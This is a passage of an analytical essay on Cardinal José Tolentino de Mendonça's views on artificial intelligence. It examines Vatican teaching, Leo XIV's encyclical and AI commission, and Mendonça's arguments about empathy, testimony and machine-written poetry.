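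A more serious objection comes from functionalism, the philosophical view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. A functionalist will reply that the dicasteries have shown only that people and machines acquire their abilities differently, and have assumed that the human way is the one that counts as thought. Alan Turing made a related point in the 1950 paper that *Antiqua et nova* cites for his test. We can't observe another person's thinking directly, so we credit one another with minds because of how we behave, and Turing saw no good reason to treat a machine differently.

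The dicasteries anticipate this in a footnote, maintaining that even a future system that could do everything a human mind can do, and seemed truly intelligent, would remain functional in nature. On its own, that just repeats the claim. Their better reply is that if performance is the measure of a mind, it can easily become the measure of a person's worth, and an unborn child or an unconscious patient will score badly. They hold that human dignity is the same in every condition because it comes from being made in the image of God.

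This is a strong reason not to rank people by output, but it doesn't show that machines cannot think, since someone could consistently believe in both equal human dignity and thinking machines. The appeal to the body doesn't settle the matter either. Catholic tradition includes angels, which are intelligent but have no bodies, and the dicasteries claim only that the *human* spirit does not normally know anything without a body. The argument ultimately depends on the soul, to which the dicasteries attribute the intellect's ability to go beyond the material world. Readers who don't believe in souls can still find a good account here of what human understanding involves, but they probably won't find a proof that nothing else could have it.

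### The encyclical and the commission

AI became central to papal teaching under Leo XIV. On 10 May 2025, two days after his election, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name with Leo XIII in mind, according to katoliku.ee's *Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Leo XIII had responded to the Industrial Revolution with the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* in 1891, and Leo XIV thought AI was bringing another such revolution, with new risks to dignity, justice and work. He signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, and published it on 25 May.

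*Magnifica Humanitas* starts from two biblical building projects, the tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem. Cardinal Michael Czerny, a Jesuit who headed the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, discussed the comparison at a European AI forum in November 2026. According to El Pregonero's *La IA debe ser un instrumento para lograr el bien común* (2026), he said that both were collective efforts, so the question is how people built them and what came of it. The builders of Babel wanted complete control over their own future and left God out.

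The encyclical is the pope's, and there is no good reason to see Mendonça's influence in it. The dicastery he runs had already published on the subject, so some consultation is plausible, but that is a guess. The dicastery's formal role in what followed is better documented.

On 12 May, three days before he signed the encyclical, Leo approved an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Czerny signed the rescript, the written record of the pope's decision, and the Vatican released it on 16 May, as de Carvalho (2026) reported in *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on artificial intelligence*. The commission has seven members. Four are the dicasteries for doctrine, communication, culture and education, and integral human development, the last of which deals with issues such as poverty and migration. The other three are the Pontifical Academies for Life, of Sciences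 and of Social Sciences. The Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the government of Vatican City send observers.

Czerny's dicastery is the coordinator for the first year. Under the rescript, quoted in the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the coordinator's task is to help the members work together and share information, including about their policies on using AI inside the Holy See. This role gives Czerny no authority over Mendonça's work on AI, nor does Mendonça gain special authority over anyone else's. The dicasteries take part through representatives, so Mendonça need not attend himself.

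The representatives first met on 17 June 2026 at Palazzo San Calisto in Rome. They described what each institution was already doing and agreed that the commission should coordinate work inside the Vatican and support initiatives outside it. *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, lists a survey of existing projects and guidelines on the use of AI within the Holy See as possible first steps. The members also thought a website could be useful, and planned to meet again in mid-July.

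On 30 June Leo named Sister Alessandra Smerilli to succeed Czerny as prefect from 1 September, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Sister Alessandra Smerilli is the new Prefect* (2026). She asked Czerny to go on coordinating the commission, and he has become its public face. On 23 November he spoke at the Pontifical Lateran University about "new forms of slavery" in the age of AI and the need to teach young people intellectual humility, as Catholic Culture reported in *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age*.

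The commission itself has been slower. In an interview published on 6 December and summarised in InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026), Czerny told the news agency Rome Reports that it meets about once a month and is "just getting started". The guidelines and the website were still in preparation, and he now hoped the guidelines would also serve dioceses, priests and ordinary Catholics around the world.

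## What he has said about artificial intelligence

Mendonça began writing about AI before he held any Vatican office. His essay *Intelligenza artificiale* appeared in the Italian Catholic daily Avvenire in May 2018, a month before Pope Francis put him in charge of the archive and library. He wrote that machines had so far taken over some human activities but stayed subordinate, and that they would next become companions, as pets are. A dog has needs, and its owner can't abandon or forget it, whereas a robot offers company without those obligations. He expected that teenagers who loved their computers for connecting them with friends would soon love them as their best friends. Now that companion chatbots exist, this looks like a good forecast.

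Mendonça is less sure about doctors in the essay. Some medical schools were proposing to replace specialists' diagnoses with those of machines, which made fewer errors. He answered that the doctor who talks to us is mortal too, and that this produces a special kind of empathy. Then he asked, "But… what if the machines were better?" and moved on. A patient might sensibly want the machine's diagnosis and the doctor's company, but Mendonça treats the two as inseparable. He also thought a computer could imitate the great masters but never anticipate what Beethoven or Picasso meant to the history of their arts. Such claims about what machines can't do have aged badly, and by 2026 he was relying on them much less.

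### The "anthropological" question

On 24 November 2022, two months into his job as prefect and six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he called AI "not a question of the future, but of today", according to Di Bussolo in *Intelligenza artificiale, servono “una critica fondata e un’adesione sorvegliata”*.

He gave his first substantial speech on artificial intelligence as prefect on 13 July 2023, when he opened a Milan conference of the Strategic Alliance of Catholic Research Universities, a network of eight institutions, by Zoom. He told the universities to work on current questions and become "great laboratories of the future", as translated in Catholic News Service's *Catholic universities must engage with AI's development, cardinal says*. He said they should take reasonable risks, in which ethics keeps its priority over technique.

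He also said that the big question behind AI "continues to be anthropological", meaning that it concerns what a human being is. If so, the main investment should go into people and their cognitive, creative, spiritual and ethical abilities. He has kept to this view. In *Quando as palavras ganham febre*, a March 2024 interview with Cappelli (2024), he said that technology asks the penultimate questions, and theology and the humanities the ultimate ones. In February 2025 he told García Herrería (2025), in *Cardinal Tolentino*, that talk of AI and transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits, comes down to the question "who is the human being?"

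This framing is convenient for a theologian because it turns an engineering subject into a theological one. It is also too general to help a university decide what to do about, for example, essays that students write with chatbots.

Mendonça came closer to that problem in the same lecture, when he drew a comparison with the debate about the invention of writing in Plato's *Phaedrus* (Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, 2023, in Portuguese). Some thought writing would make people wiser and help their memory. Others feared that people would stop exercising their memory, pick up a great deal of information without being taught, and think they were learned when they mostly knew nothing. Mendonça reported both opinions without choosing between them. The fear applies fairly well to a student who hands in a chatbot's essay, but Plato himself used writing to record it, and Mendonça, as a former head of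 the Vatican Library, has little reason to regret that writing was invented.

### Workers, faces and seeds

His most political text on AI is the introduction to a collection of studies that the same network produced with a Vatican foundation. An extract appeared in L'Osservatore Romano's *Per la cura della casa comune* in December 2025. He wrote that Leo XIV faced a "new invisibility", that of platform workers, "digital migrants" and people shut out of the data economy. He objected to automated decisions, insecure platform work and impersonal metrics that dehumanise workers. He called a *Rerum Novarum* for the age of algorithms "a concrete necessity" and predicted that Leo would not hesitate to renew the Church's social teaching. The encyclical followed five months later, though Leo's choice of name had already pointed to it. Mendonça says clearly what is wrong with treating work as a commodity,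 but he proposes no rules on pay, contracts or dismissal.

In late 2025 he suggested that Australian Catholic University collect Pope Leo XIV's early reflections on education and AI, according to the university's *ACU launches landmark book exploring Pope Leo XIV’s reflections on education*. He wrote the foreword to the resulting book, *Maps of Hope* (2026).

On 21 May 2026, Tolentino de Mendonça spoke in Rome about deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings or images that make people appear to say or do things they never did. He was addressing a conference on preserving human voices and faces, which the Vatican's communication department organised with his own department, according to the Holy See Press Office (2026). He said that when a deepfake gives someone's face to words that person never spoke, "it is the very grammar of the human encounter that is altered" (Adibuah, 2026, *Vatican warns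 that AI ‘deepfakes’ threaten the human experience*).

Mendonça was building on Pope Leo's January message, *Custodire voci e volti umani* (Holy See Press Office, 2026), which describes face and voice as unique to each person and as the basis of every encounter. This explains the word "grammar". A forged video harms the person in it and also gives everyone else a reason to doubt genuine faces and voices, so Mendonça warned of damage to the social, cultural and political fabric as well as to individuals. Citing Leo, he added that the aim was to guide digital innovation, not to stop it.

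On 2 June he received 46 leaders from universities in the Lasallian tradition, which goes back to the French priest and educator John Baptist de La Salle. *Il cardinale Tolentino ai Lasalliani* (La Salle, 2026), an account by their international association, does not always separate his views from the group's. The general discussion included a warning that many jobs could become obsolete and that universities must help students prepare for this. Mendonça and his staff said that technology is not harmful in itself and that what matters is how people use it and who benefits. The group agreed that education should help AI reduce global inequality instead of concentrating its advantages among those who already have them.

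He closed with an appeal of his own, saying that because AI speeds up change, education has to slow down and leave room for reflection and experiment. "Education is like planting a seed," he said, and the seed then needs time. He had told Cappelli much the same in 2024, when he blamed a breathless pace of life for much of the polarisation in public debate. A student whose intended job may disappear before graduation would find this advice hard to follow, and he did not say how universities should reconcile slower education with such rapid change.

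### Control, regulation and weapons

Mendonça has said little about the largest dangers people associate with AI. He seems never to have spoken publicly about human extinction or, in his own name, about autonomous weapons, although a remark in a homily or local interview could easily have gone unnoticed.

He came closest to discussing the loss of control over AI in the 2025 introduction. He wrote that confusing artificial with human intelligence can give people the illusion that they can control technology totally. It can also tempt them to credit machines with human characteristics and end up submitting to them. Both are mistakes in human judgement, whereas researchers who worry about losing control usually mean that a capable system might pursue aims its makers did not intend. That danger may follow if total control is an illusion, but he doesn't take the thought further. At the 2022 embassy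 event, another speaker, the jurist and politician Giuliano Amato, brought up the runaway computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

He has said slightly more about regulation. In the Milan lecture he said the new era was still largely to be discovered and regulated. He then quoted Francis at length, including the view that society cannot simply trust the moral sense of the people who design algorithms. Francis wanted intermediate bodies to represent the ethical concerns of users and educators. By quoting this with approval, Mendonça sided against leaving the matter to the companies, but he has not publicly backed any particular law.

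Tolentino de Mendonça has addressed AI weapons only by signing *Antiqua et nova*, in which the two dicasteries ask for guarantees that no military technology can decide by itself whom to shoot (Periódico Avenida, 2025). The document commits his office to that position, but in his own speeches he keeps to education, work and the arts, probably because those are his department's responsibilities.

### The empathy argument

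Mendonça set out his most philosophical case about machines in the Holy See Press Office's *L’empatia è una risorsa che le università cattoliche portano in sé*, a text of 7 August 2026 presenting the first Triennial of Contemporary Art of Catholic Universities. The exhibition brings together about a hundred artists and seven universities, from Boston to Luanda.

He begins with the history of the word "empathy", which dates from the late nineteenth century and at first mainly described how a viewer feels himself into a work of art. The German philosopher Theodor Lipps developed the idea into a general theory that also covered people. As Mendonça summarizes the theory, someone who looks at a face projects his own inner states onto it and works out by analogy what the other person feels.

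The second step is an objection that Mendonça credits to the circle around Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it. If everything I recognise in your face comes from me, I see only my own reflection. Edith Stein, a student of Husserl's who later became a Carmelite nun, wrote her doctoral dissertation on this problem. She answered that we experience another person's pain as theirs, without living it as they do. Mendonça calls this a kind of humility, because the other person remains distinct from us.

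Following Pope Leo, Tolentino de Mendonça says that an artificial system can reproduce the outward signs of compassion but cannot suffer with those who suffer or truly rejoice with those who rejoice. He therefore argues that people should not hand their relationships over to algorithms and that universities should train empathy. He considers art good practice for empathy, since viewers have to pause and let a work affect them before they classify it.

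His history is a little unfair to Lipps, who rejected the idea that we infer other people's feelings by analogy with our own. Stein's objection was also somewhat different. Lipps thought that a spectator absorbed in an acrobat's performance becomes inwardly one with the acrobat, and Stein replied that the two remain separate. Correcting this doesn't weaken his argument, because in either version Lipps overlooks the other person.

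Mendonça's argument from Stein's account of empathy to a conclusion about machines is weaker, because he treats empathy and compassion as the same. For Stein, empathy is an awareness of someone's grief as theirs, and it does not require the empathiser to grieve too. Suffering with someone is compassion, which goes further. A program that detected a user's grief, kept track of whose it was and responded suitably would be doing part of what Stein describes without suffering.

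He could reply that Stein's empathy is an experience, so a system that has no experiences cannot have it, however accurately it reads faces. He leaves out another argument from her dissertation, in which she thought we meet other people through their living bodies. We see a hand resting on a table as pressing against it, which is not how we see a book lying there. A chatbot has no body of this kind and has never been hurt, so this argument would support his case about chatbots, though less clearly about a robot with touch sensors.

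Mendonça's argument then depends on whether machines have experiences, and he relies on the pope for the answer. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that Cardinal Fernández, the prefect for doctrine, also counted AI's inability to suffer, grow and love among the encyclical's central arguments. But neither cardinal's endorsement is evidence that AI lacks these abilities.

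A better defence is that engineers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, which is full of sympathy, so a model will produce sympathetic sentences whether or not it feels anything. The sentences are therefore no evidence of feeling. That is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot's condolences express grief, but it doesn't show that machines cannot feel, because a future machine that did feel something would produce the same words. Mendonça could have claimed only that we have no good reason to think today's machines suffer, and his advice to universities would still stand.

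Lipps's idea of projection may be more useful to him than he notices. It is a poor account of how friends understand each other, but it describes rather well what a lonely person does with a chatbot: the user supplies the feeling and then finds it in the replies. The same idea explains the appeal of the companion robot in the 2018 essay.

### The testimony argument

On 16 September 2026 Mendonça took part in Book 2.0, a literary event in Lisbon, on a panel about a world that moves faster than its values. He was so hoarse that he asked the presenter, Sílvia Alberto, to read his text aloud. The argument about AI came near the end, and the quotations in Comunidade Cultura e Arte allow a reconstruction:

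1. AI can produce images, dialogue and whole narratives faster than any human being ever will.
2. A story has value because someone "lived it, suffered it, looked it in the eyes" before telling it.
3. Nobody has lived what a machine narrates. Its text is a simulation, and a simulation is not testimony, even when people mistake one for the other.
4. The danger, therefore, is not that machines learn to tell stories. It is that people under pressure to be efficient, and surrounded by ever more uniform algorithmic output, forget why stories matter.

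He does not state the first half of the third step, but his argument depends on it. His remedy was the culture of the book, which he called "an authentic natural barrier" against this forgetting, because every book reminds readers that a real story begins with one human being looking at another. This is too hopeful, because people already sell books that AI wrote, and an author's name on the cover doesn't prove that the author lived what the book describes.

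The second step has a more basic problem because, read literally, it excludes most literature and much of what formed him. No one lived his grandmother's legends, and the two debtors in the parable from his thesis never existed. Alberto Caeiro, whom he quoted when he explained the value of wonder to Cappelli, is a shepherd poet invented by Fernando Pessoa. Caeiro says in the first line of his best-known sequence that he never kept sheep. The line Tolentino quoted was "the astonishing reality of things is my discovery of every day".

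Pessoa also suggests a reply in his poem "Autopsicografia", where the poet is a pretender so thorough that he even feigns the pain he really feels. Caeiro's life is made up, but Pessoa himself had looked at things and been astonished by them. Mendonça's "lived" can reasonably mean that the teller has drawn on a life, whether or not the events took place. His grandmother meets this standard, since she cared enough about King Sebastian to grieve when she stopped seeing him.

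Machines may also meet a condition this loose, however, because a language model's sentences draw on the lives of the millions of people whose writing it was trained on. Mendonça likes to quote the Portuguese poet Adília Lopes, who said she was often "a work of others", and he applies the idea to himself, but it applies far more literally to a language model.

His distinction depends on a witness answering for what he says. A listener can ask a witness how he knows, catch him in a lie or see him change his mind, but cannot question any of the millions of people behind a model's sentence. In August he told Il Foglio that the word is humanity's greatest invention and "always goes hand in hand with listening", which fits this reading. The scene in Lisbon fits it too, since Alberto spoke every word of his text, but it was still his testimony because he stood behind it. The reading does not settle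 whether an account is testimony when someone lives through an event and then has AI write it up. If a shipwreck survivor checks every sentence and signs the result, it is hard to say why it should not count.

Readers often can't tell AI writing from human writing. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed this for poetry in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They mixed poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. The participants, who were mostly not poetry experts, did slightly worse than chance at identifying which were which. In a second experiment, readers generally rated the AI poems higher, but they rated a poem lower when told that AI had written it. ChatGPT 3.5 was already an old model at the time, and current models are far more capable.

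Mendonça concedes most of this in his third step, where he allows that people may confuse the simulation with the real thing. The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023) had defended the same position three years earlier in *O sonho da máquina criativa*. He argues that a machine that passes for human shows skill at resembling us, and that counting this as creativity confuses being with seeming. He adds that the success of machine-made music reveals less about the programs than about how simple our musical taste is. Porter and Machery similarly suspect that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand.

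Ratings fell when readers learned that the author was an AI, which can support either side. A sceptic will call this prejudice, since the words had not changed. Mendonça can say that the readers had learned something relevant, just as someone would reread a love letter differently after learning it was forged. I find no reason in the experiment itself to prefer either view.

The experiment can't show which view is right, but it does show that readers care about a poem's origin and can't tell it from reading the poem. If Mendonça is right that origin matters, readers need someone to tell them what it is. Labels on machine-written books would be a natural extension of the rule in *Antiqua et nova* against passing machines off as people, though he does not appear to have asked for them.
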